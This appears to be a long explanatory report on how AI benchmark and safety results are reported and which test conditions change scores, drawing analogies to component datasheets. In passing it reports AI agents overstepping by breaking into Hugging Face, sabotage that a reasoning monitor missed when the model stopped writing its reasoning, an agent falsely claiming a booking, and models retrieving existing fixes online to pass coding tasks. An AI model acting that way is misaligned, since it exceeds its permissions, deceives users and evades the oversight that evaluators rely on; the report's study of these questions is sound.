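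Excluding those tasks makes sense if the figure describes the model, since the fallback model did the work. But a customer who pays for the service might get the fallback model on similar tasks and would want to know how well the two models perform together. *EvalCards* raises the same problem with an earlier reporting format for AI services, where readers can't easily separate evidence about the model from properties of the service around it.

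OpenAI built the test behind its 0% figure after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The figure is hard to interpret because the sentence that reports it doesn't include the number of runs. A model that oversteps 10% of the time has about a 12% chance of getting through 20 runs without doing so, but practically no chance of getting through 200. The same sentence mentions a lack of production safeguards only for GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-6 Astra had safeguards in the test, they may account for part of the improvement.

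Digital Applied's headline figure of 0.41% for Fable 5 has two possible meanings, and a security engineer would plan very differently for each. If Anthropic counted the share of individual attempts that succeed, and attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed in about 56% of scenarios. If it counted the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the attacker would fail in more than 99% of them.

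Anthropic reports some safety results much like a datasheet, with separate values for separate conditions. Digital Applied reports that in one test, a monitor that could read Fable 5's written reasoning caught all of the model's sabotage, but 9.2% went undetected when the model stopped writing its reasoning down. A customer who can't monitor the reasoning knows to use the 9.2% figure.

Developers also publish results that have no equivalent on a datasheet. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that the models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. This shows that they can do it, much as one working circuit shows that a design can work, but it doesn't give the typical time for such a task or the longest it might take.

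Readers can easily mistake thresholds in system cards for limits on what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its tests of biological ability by whether they help to assess "High" or "Critical" capability, categories that classify how dangerous a model's abilities are. When OpenAI concludes that a model is below Critical, it is judging the evidence from its tests, not guaranteeing that no user will ever get more out of the model than the tests did.

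The cards also change after publication. Besides correcting the effort level for Vending-Bench, Anthropic corrected figures in three parts of the Fable 5 card that were labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". The two versions have different safeguards, so the label identifies a test condition.

Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI made changes to help readers interpret the results. It clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model, and explained how its honeypot test, which gives a model a tempting chance to misbehave, relates to the training. A good result on situations like those in training is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in unfamiliar ones. OpenAI also added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Texas Instruments gives a similar warning about values outside the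 minimum and maximum columns of its datasheets, but it guarantees the values in those columns.

### Missing settings in published results

The best evidence of how AI results are usually reported is an audit by Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluation Cards*, a project to bring published test results together in one format. (The project is separate from the similarly named *EvalCards*.) The audit covers about 102,000 results contributed by 30 organizations, for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

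Reuel and colleagues started with a shared repository of test results drawn from three software packages for running evaluations, public leaderboards and direct contributions. They matched different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and did the same for benchmarks. Finding out what a score covers can also take some tracing. In one of their examples, a score of 0.994 reported for GPT-5 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, was for one part of a subset called MATH-500.

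They then checked each combination of model, benchmark and metric for the minimum settings needed to rerun the test. For an ordinary benchmark, these are only the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum output length. For tests of agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the minimum also includes the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

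At least one of these settings was missing for 48,698 of the 50,461 combinations, or 96.5%. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agents, the plan and run limits were always missing. In a component datasheet with the same gaps, almost none of the values would have a complete entry in the conditions column.

Developers reported fewer of the basic settings than third parties did. The repository had results from both the developer and a third party for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, the third parties' records included 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' included 0.0%.

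Independent checks are also rare. Of the model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups in which several organizations had reported the same kind of score, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them (51.9%). Only 7.2% of all pairs with results from more than one party showed a gap that large.

A gap of 5% can occur without anyone having made a mistake. The 5% threshold is the same for every benchmark and ignores chance variation, but on a 30-question test, getting two more questions right raises the score by almost seven points. The organizations may also have used different settings. Because so many settings are unreported, readers often can't tell which explanation is right.

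The audit by Reuel and colleagues can count a setting only if it reached the records they collected. If a developer prints the temperature in a system card and nobody copies it into the repository, the audit counts it as missing. The 0.0% therefore describes developers' results in this repository and doesn't show that developers never publish their settings. Anthropic's correction about Vending-Bench shows that its card does give effort levels, but effort isn't on the audit's minimum list, so including it wouldn't improve the count.

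Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps are in the public record itself and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. This is partly fair, but system cards are also part of the public record. The audit still shows that scores are listed without their settings, so someone who compares models on a leaderboard will usually not see the test conditions, even if the developer published them elsewhere.

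The minimum list leaves out the hardware and the random seed (a number that fixes the sequence of random choices), so a result could include everything on the list and still be impossible to reproduce exactly. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information on a longer list of 28 items, which also covers things such as a benchmark's goals, intended uses and known limitations.

### What reporting guidance asks for

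Governments have begun to describe what a good report should contain. In January 2026, the US agency NIST published a draft of voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, that covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. It aims to make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. In July, the best practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to the initial public draft.

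The network's members are nine countries and the European Union, and its document builds on NIST's. It recommends that evaluators record almost everything missing from the results in the audit, including the model version, the company that served the model, the temperature, the reasoning effort and the prompts. The company matters because the same model can have materially different capabilities when different providers run it. The document also recommends stating whether safeguards were on or off, which would settle the question about GPT-6 Astra's 0%.

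The network recommends running several trials per question, because a model's answers can vary even at a temperature of zero. It also recommends that reports include standard errors, confidence intervals or a similar measure of uncertainty, and that evaluators check a sample of grades against human judgements when another language model does the grading.

Evaluators should also use separate questions for adjusting the test and for the final score. The network suggests 70–80% for adjustment and 20–30% for the score as a starting point. Someone who improves a prompt until the model does well on particular questions, then reports the score on those questions, is like a manufacturer who adjusts a few units by hand and publishes their measurements as typical of the production line.

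The document also asks evaluators to explain how they combined repeated attempts. If a model solves a task in half of its attempts, its average score is 50%. If the evaluator instead counts the task as solved when any of five independent attempts succeeds, the expected score is about 97%. Both figures are legitimate, just as the OPAx990's typical offset can be 0 or 385 µV depending on the definition.

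The network comes closest to the two columns of a datasheet in its discussion of summary statistics, where it suggests mean accuracy for typical performance and "worst-case statistics for risk assessment". But this worst case is still a measurement, and the network doesn't ask anyone to state a guaranteed limit. Suppose a model refuses 97% of harmful requests in a test, but only 60% on its weakest topic. The 60% is the worst result the evaluator found. On a topic outside the test, the model might refuse only 30%, and neither the developer nor the evaluator has promised otherwise.

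The network's guidance is for third-party evaluators who run automated tests of what a model can do. It doesn't cover attempts to break through safeguards or measurements of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the two safety figures in the table above come from tests of these kinds. The network mentions that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers' evaluations to be valid and reproducible, a requirement on the quality of the test rather than the performance of the model.

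Some researchers have written more specialized formats, such as STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. Reuel and colleagues compared earlier formats and judged that STREAM partly covers what a report should contain, but it has no format for the data from individual runs. An outsider would need those data to recalculate a developer's average or look for the worst result behind it.

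## Which test conditions change a model's score, and by how much?

The settings missing from published results matter only if changing them would change the score. A component datasheet shows how much a limit loosens over a wider temperature range, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide some comparable figures for AI evaluations. Most of these experiments rerun the same questions with one setting changed and compare the scores in percentage points ("points" below).

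Part of any difference between two scores is due to chance, because a model rarely works through a task the same way twice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points even when the settings were unchanged.

### Model version and serving provider

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and its replacement, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With the OpenCode harness, the old version solved 19 tasks and the new one solved 27, a gain of 18 percentage points. With the mini-SWE-agent harness, the old version solved 22 tasks, and the new one solved 21 in its first run and 20 in its second.

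The same version of a model can also perform differently on different companies' servers. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the learned numbers that define the model, so anyone can run the model. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares 15 companies that host one of OpenAI's open-weight models. On a combination of three tests, the hosts' accuracy ranges from 78% to 104% of a reference service's. If the reference scored 50%, the hosts would score between 39% and 52%.

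Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks independently, found several causes of score differences between hosts in a similar comparison. Some hosts cut answers off early or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. Others rejected requests when too many arrived at once, and Epoch AI marked a question wrong if it still had no answer after three retries. The hosts' faults are in the service rather than the model, but a customer would run into them too.

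Serving software, also called an inference engine, can change a model's answers even when everything is working correctly. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every candidate. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most probable one. But computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and engines order their calculations differently to gain speed. When two candidates are almost tied, rounding can determine which one the model picks, and all the later text depends on that choice. Processing several users' requests in one batch can have the same effect, which is one reason answers vary even at a temperature of zero.

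Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open-weight models through five inference engines and a reference program. They kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same and set the temperature to zero. The largest gap was on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, where DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, scored 78.5% in the reference program and 61.9% in the Ollama engine. Qwen3 30B stayed within 0.1 points on the same benchmark. Pape and colleagues trace the gaps partly to rounding and partly to the engines' default settings, which an evaluator can correct. The choice of engine also changed the DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, by up to 8.9 points.

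### Prompt format and sampling settings

A prompt usually specifies the answer format, and a grading program then searches for an answer in that format. If the model writes "the second option" instead of the required "B", the program may mark a correct answer wrong.

Evaluators have no standard prompt or temperature, even for simple tests. Epoch AI compared four software libraries that run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. All four word the instructions differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on a gpt-oss model, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That gap is about 12 questions, too few to rule out chance, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much. The experiment therefore limits how large the effect could be for this model, but it doesn't show that there is one.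 Epoch AI adds that prompts used to matter more for simple benchmarks and can still have a large effect on agents.

### Reasoning effort and token budget

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and if the working reaches the token limit, the model may never give an answer. In the 2026 paper *Think Again or Think Longer?*, raising the limit from 4,096 to 6,144 tokens improved the score on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, by 9.0 points, and raising it again to 8,192 added another 8.0 points. Together, the two increases added only about 800 tokens per question on average, because most questions didn't need the longer limit.

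An agent's token budget covers a whole attempt, which may involve hundreds of steps. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. They used one harness throughout and made five attempts per task under each of two feedback conditions. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). These were the average gains over the highest budget that published evaluations typically use:

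| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
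| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and the gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models. A low limit can be enough. HealthBench's typical limit is the lowest in the table, yet multiplying it by more than 600 barely changed the score.

### Number of attempts and choice of answer

Allowing more attempts raises a model's score because the model may get lucky on a later try or learn from an earlier one. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers to each task and gave credit if any was right. Compared with scoring only the first answer, this added between 6.4 points (FrontierMath) and 17.3 points (Humanity's Last Exam).

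Feedback made a large difference on some benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points in the half of the trials where the models were told whether each submission was correct, and 9.3 points in the other half, where they received only an acknowledgement. A programmer who can run a test suite has feedback similar to the first kind, but a patient asking a medical question doesn't.

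A model's score also depends on which of its submissions counts. Crediting any correct submission assumes that someone can tell it from the wrong ones. When McFadyen and colleagues instead counted only the first or last submission in the trials without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

### Harness and tools

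According to *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, a harness controls what the model sees, how the computer carries out the model's actions and when the attempt ends. For example, it might show the model a whole file or only a few lines, or end the attempt after one failed command instead of letting the model try again.

Several papers report that changing the harness can change a model's score by a large amount. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. On *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests the analysis of biological data, the same model scored 38.4%, 48.1% and 61.7% in three different harnesses.

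Liu and Han argue that many such comparisons are hard to interpret because, in most of them, each combination was run only once and the variation between identical runs was not measured. In some, one harness was also connected to the benchmark better than another. In one study they cite, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated runs for every model. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the result on 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning the model in the same harness. Changing the model altered 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, scores from different harnesses were within 5 points of each other in eight of twelve comparisons.

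The exceptions depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses, probably because of a length limit on each response. When the limit cut off a response, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. 34 OpenCode attempts ended with a cut-off response, and 33 of those failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode instead beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

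*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) similarly found that the choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. However, one model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two. For current models on ordinary coding tasks, large harness effects are therefore uncommon, but knowing the harness is not enough to predict which models will show them.

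Changing the information a harness gives the model can have a larger effect. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether models followed a bank's conduct rules in 156 cases. Qwen3.8-flash-next complied in 93.6% of cases in a harness with a reviewer, but in 82.1% in a harness where it had to search for the rules. It was the most compliant of the four models in the first harness and the least compliant in the second, although the differences between models ranked next to each other could be due to chance.

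Internet access can also let a model look up the answers. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved an existing fix instead of working one out in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-Bench Pro. After Cursor restricted internet access and hid each project's history, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

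### Computing resources and time limits

Agents run programs, so they can fail a task because the computer has too little memory. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that Anthropic began after its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's system shut down any attempt that exceeded the recommended memory, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses.

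Anthropic then ran one Claude model on the same tasks with the same harness at six levels of resources, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit at all. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement. Some of the extra successes came from approaches that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of standard tools, which exhausts a small computer's memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory, so a strict limit favours their approach.

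The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Time limits can also affect scores, though not in every test. Liu and Han reran one model in OpenCode with a much longer time limit, which eliminated every timeout but changed the number of solved tasks by only one.

### The grader

Anthropic's engineers give the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation. A grader that reads only the agent's message would pass the agent, but one that checks the database would fail it.

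Language models used as judges differ in accuracy, and a judge's accuracy sometimes depends on its settings. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared judges' decisions to pass or fail a proof with reference grades. GPT-OSS-120B's decisions matched 72% of the grades at its lowest reasoning effort and 84% at its highest. Gemini 3.1 Pro's decisions matched 84% at both its default and high settings.

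These percentages don't translate directly into points on a benchmark. A judge that agrees with 72 of 100 reference grades gets 28 wrong. If it passes 20 bad proofs and fails 8 good ones, the model's score is 12 points too high, but if it makes 14 mistakes of each kind, they cancel out and the score is correct.

Automatic tests can be faulty too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Two evaluators who removed different sets of broken tasks would report different scores for the same work.

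### The conditions in order of size

This table ranks the conditions by the largest change in the experiments above:

| Condition | Comparison | Source | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | First answer or any of many | McFadyen and colleagues | 5.3 to 25.2 |
| Internet and project history | Open or restricted | Cursor | 14.1 to 20.7 |
| Model version | DeepSeek-V4-Flash or V4.1-Flash | Liu and Han | 3.3 to 17.8 |
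| Token budget | Smaller or larger | McFadyen and colleagues; *Think Again or Think Longer?* | 0.3 to 17.0 |
| Serving software | Six programs | Pape and colleagues | 0.1 to 16.6 |
| Harness | Three coding harnesses | Liu and Han | 0.2 to 14 |
| Computing resources | Recommended amount or more | Anthropic | 1.5 to 6 |
| Prompt and temperature | Several combinations | Epoch AI | Up to 6, possibly chance |
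| Grader | Lower or higher reasoning effort | *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* | Not measured in points |

The order of the rows is approximate. McFadyen and colleagues averaged over six models, while the largest figure for serving software comes from one small model, and a different choice of benchmarks could easily swap neighbouring rows. The effects also can't simply be added together, because the rows overlap. For instance, a larger token budget gives a model room for more attempts.

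The conditions fall into two groups, and this grouping is more reliable than their exact order. Extra attempts, a larger budget and internet access give the model more resources, so an evaluator should expect them to raise the score. Serving software and coding harnesses are not supposed to affect the score and usually change it little, so an evaluator may not notice the occasional combination that lowers the score by 10 points or more.

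### A 13-point gap and its cause

In August 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b on several hosts with the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. It ran the test 32 times on each host and requested high reasoning effort. The median score was 93.3% on six of the hosts but 80.0% on Microsoft's Azure, a difference of four questions out of 30 (Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*).

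Lucas Pickup, a Microsoft engineer, explained that Azure had been running an old version of the inference engine vLLM that ignored the effort setting, so every request for high effort ran at medium. Microsoft updated the software, and within days Azure's median score was also 93.3%. The weights and questions did not change, so the effort setting accounts for the whole gap.

A conditions column listing "reasoning effort: high" would have been wrong for Azure, even though the evaluator had requested high effort. Epoch AI found a similar fault in requests sent to Amazon's service through an intermediary, where all three effort levels performed the same. An evaluator can detect this kind of fault by running a few questions at two effort levels and checking whether the amount of reasoning changes.

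In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that most developers' published scores on GPQA closely matched its own reruns, so gaps this large aren't typical when developers report their own results on a simple test.

### Scores as curves

Component datasheets usually include graphs of typical values against temperature, supply voltage or frequency. A designer whose circuit runs at 70 °C can read the value for that temperature instead of using the figure for 25 °C. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues for reporting AI results similarly, as a curve of score against computing budget.

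The slope at the end of the curve shows whether the test stopped too soon. McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast each score was still rising at the largest token budget, and called growth weak if ten times as many tokens would add less than one point. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving faster than that at 10 million tokens, so their final scores are lower bounds on what they could do with more. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, so a customer has little reason to pay for more.

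Testing dangerous abilities at a single token budget can be seriously misleading. AISI measures the length of a cybersecurity task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the most capable models, this length rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models also gained more than older ones from the larger budget, so a comparison at 2.5 million tokens would understate how quickly the risk is growing.

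A graph of score against cost can help a buyer decide whether a higher score is worth paying for. In Liu and Han's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode, a difference that could be due to chance. The cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

McFadyen and colleagues count the model's best answer to each task from the moment the model first submits it, so their curves cannot fall, even if the model later replaces that answer with a worse one. A customer who receives only the final answer needs a curve based on final answers.

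### Between the tested settings

Chip makers can rely on an amplifier's behavior changing smoothly between the temperatures they test, but many AI test conditions, such as the choice of coding agent or inference engine, have no natural scale. Testing a model with Claude Code and OpenCode therefore can't guarantee its score with a third coding agent.

Even when a setting's values run from low to high, its effect on the score can be hard to predict. In Anthropic's experiment, the score didn't change detectably between the recommended resources and three times that amount, then rose by almost 4 points when Anthropic removed the limit. Drawing a straight line between the two extremes would have predicted a gain by three times the recommended amount, which the experiment didn't detect.

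Each developer defines its own "low", "medium" and "high" effort settings, and a higher setting does not always improve a model's score. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that the maximum setting reduced accuracy for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond and for GPT-5.2 on a coding benchmark. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a study based on a guessing game, Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort sometimes used up its 64,000-token output limit before it finished answering. At medium effort, it outperformed two rival models at high effort.

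The effect of one condition can also depend on another, so an evaluator can't add up the effects the way an engineer adds up the allowances on an op amp datasheet. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2.2 points in Claude Code and 3.4 in OpenCode.

A developer can therefore support a figure only for the combinations of conditions it has tested, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Three harnesses, five inference engines and three effort levels make 45 combinations for one model on one benchmark. Adding a fourth harness would require another 15 tests, because the model's performance in it can't be safely estimated from the first 45.

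## What would typical and minimum values mean for a benchmark score?

A chip maker needs typical and minimum values because its chips differ from one another. Every customer of a given version of an AI model gets the same weights, so copies differ only through the effects of serving software and hardware. But the model still solves some tasks and fails others, its answer can depend on how a customer words the question, and it may answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next.

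Anyone reporting a typical value for a model has to specify which population it describes. A score of 90% could be the average over 500 particular questions, over all questions of that kind, or over all the ways of wording them. Stanford AIMS Lab reports that sensitivity to prompts and disagreement between annotators (the people who label or grade answers) are often larger than the differences between models that researchers are trying to measure.

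Two models can both average 90% on a benchmark but differ in how consistently they answer each question. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator runs each model five times on 500 questions. Model A always solves the same 450 questions and always fails the other 50. Model B has a 90% chance of solving any question on any run, and each run is independent of the others.

Real models fall somewhere between A and B. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, reports how GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and solved the rest only in some runs.

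The difference affects what a customer can do about the failures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that when a model fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, its users can plan around them. A company using model A could send those questions to a person, but a company using model B wouldn't know which ones to send, because model B can fail on any question.

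### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) names two averages that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's success rate on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is its expected success rate over the wider population of similar questions. The two usually have the same best estimate, here 90%, but different uncertainty.

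Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for generalized accuracy. In words:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance within questions ÷ runs per question) ÷ number of questions

The variance between questions measures how much a model's chance of success differs across questions. The variance within questions measures how much its results differ when it answers the same question again. For both invented models, the two add up to 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1). All of that variance is between questions for model A and within questions for model B.

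The standard error is the square root of the variance of the score. For model A, it is √(0.09 ÷ 500), or 1.3 percentage points. For model B, which was run five times on the 500 questions, it is √(0.09 ÷ (5 × 500)), or 0.6 points. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors from the average gives a one-sided 95% lower bound, which the true average will exceed in 95% of such tests.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
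| Average score | 90% | 90% |
| Questions solved in all five runs | 90% | 59% |
| Questions solved in at least one run | 90% | practically 100% |
| Standard error, benchmark accuracy | 0 | 0.6 points |
| Standard error, generalized accuracy | 1.3 points | 0.6 points |
| Lower bound, generalized accuracy | 87.8% | 89.0% |

Model A is perfectly consistent, yet its lower bound is below model B's. Its first answer to each question determines the other four, so its 2,500 answers provide no more information than 500 would. A hundred runs per question would leave its standard error at 1.3 points, while model B's would fall to 0.13. An evaluator can learn more about model A's generalized accuracy only by writing more questions. For benchmark accuracy, model A has the higher lower bound. The questions are fixed, so the variance between them drops out of the formula, and the evaluator knows model A's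 score exactly.

An evaluator who treated all 2,500 answers as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.6 points for both models and report an unjustified bound of 89.0% for model A. Miller warns against this mistake and works out how much extra runs help in a less extreme case, where a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly across questions from 0 to 1. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

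Related questions lower the bound further. Suppose the 500 questions come in groups of ten, each group about one text, and model A fails all ten questions on five of the texts. The test then effectively has only 50 questions, so the model's standard error rises to 4.2 points and its lower bound falls to 83.0%. In real results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on the reading test DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages.

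Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation, but it also changes what the evaluator is measuring. If model B answers each question with a single letter and gives the right letter a 90% probability, then at a temperature of zero it will pick the right letter every time (setting aside rounding) and score 100%. A customer who runs the model at a higher temperature would learn very little from that score.

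### Twenty-two models on three benchmarks

Keller and colleagues tested these ideas on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). The usual interval calculation divides the spread of the scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the study, says this gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. The calculation is valid for generalized accuracy, though running more trials per question makes it more precise.

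Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. This could happen with a hypothetical model C that always solves 440 of the 500 questions and fails 60, all of which model A solves. Model C is certainly two points worse than model A on this benchmark. But the two models disagree on 110 questions, so the standard error of the difference over similar questions is 2.1 points, and a new set of 500 could easily reverse the order. The ranking is reliable for a customer who cares about these exact questions, but anyone else has reason to treat the two models as roughly equal.

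The NIST study also used a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, the method assumes that the chance of a right answer depends on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty, and that the difficulties follow a bell curve. It gives narrower intervals than simple averaging but relies on more assumptions, such as the shape of that curve. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data.

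The method also separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. A group of the tested models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid. Results on the table questions were more consistent from run to run but differed more from one question to the next, as with model A. Results on the logic questions were closer to model B's. A typical value of 83% would be correct for both tasks, but a customer would need to take different precautions for each.

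One weakness of generalized accuracy is that nobody has defined the population of questions. An engineer can take a random sample of amplifiers from a real production line, but benchmark authors write questions, discard some and publish the rest. Miller's formula assumes that the published questions are a random sample from a hypothetical, infinite collection. Adding 500 questions by the same authors would narrow the interval, but it wouldn't show that the questions resemble a customer's. In the NIST study, GPQA Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models, so a chemistry company should expect a lower score than the printed average.

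METR faced this problem when it replaced its set of tasks. METR (2026) judged the new set better overall but acknowledged that the change slightly altered the quantity it was estimating. It concluded that evaluators need to define the distribution of tasks they want to measure performance on. Without that definition, a developer could raise a typical value by changing the questions, and a customer could not tell.

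### A bound on an average

The lower bounds of 87.8% and 89.0% each apply to an average, although they resemble datasheet minimums. A datasheet minimum applies to every unit, so a customer can complain about a single unit that falls below it, even if the others are good. One wrong answer from model A doesn't give a customer the same grounds for complaint, because the developer never said that particular answer would be right.

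A customer receives individual answers from a model, so the minimum is the score of its worst answer. With right-or-wrong grading, that minimum is zero for any model that ever makes a mistake.

Even a batch of answers can score below the bound without disproving it. If the true average is exactly 90%, about one in five batches of 100 new questions will score below 87.8% by chance. The customer would need thousands of answers to show that the developer's figure was too high.

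The average can also be a poor guide to the success rate of a customer whose questions are all alike. If a company asks model A the same sort of question every day, and model A fails that sort of question, the company's success rate is 0%. With model B, every customer gets about 90% in the long run, so the average describes each customer better even though model B's answers are less reliable.

### Success on every run

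One way to get closer to a minimum is to count a question as solved only if the model succeeds in every run. With five runs, this lowers model B's score from 90% to 59% (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59) and leaves model A's at 90%. With ten runs, model B's score falls to 35%.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend this kind of reporting and call the mean success rate the least informative form of evidence. They would count a run as a success only if the agent also leaves files and records in the correct state and causes no side effects. They consider a reliability claim valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a specified range of use and documented evidence. These requirements are close to the preconditions for a guaranteed limit.

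Success in five runs doesn't guarantee success in a sixth. Model B solves about 295 questions in all five runs, but it would fail about 30 of them in one more run. If a developer published the 295 as tasks the model does reliably, the list would include some that it solved by luck. The same kind of list would be correct for model A. Five runs can't always distinguish reliable success from luck on a single question, because a model with a 50% chance of solving the question in each run still has a 3% chance of solving it in all five.

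The most thorough measurements of this kind come from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. An earlier version of the paper, which Princeton's comment to NIST drew on, covered 14 models, and readers found a mistake in its calculation of outcome consistency.

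They ran each task five times at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it, tried five other wordings of each instruction, and made some of the tools fail on purpose. They calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions, put them in a similar order and cost a similar amount |
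| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changes in data formats and rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for tasks the agent completes, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the violations could do |

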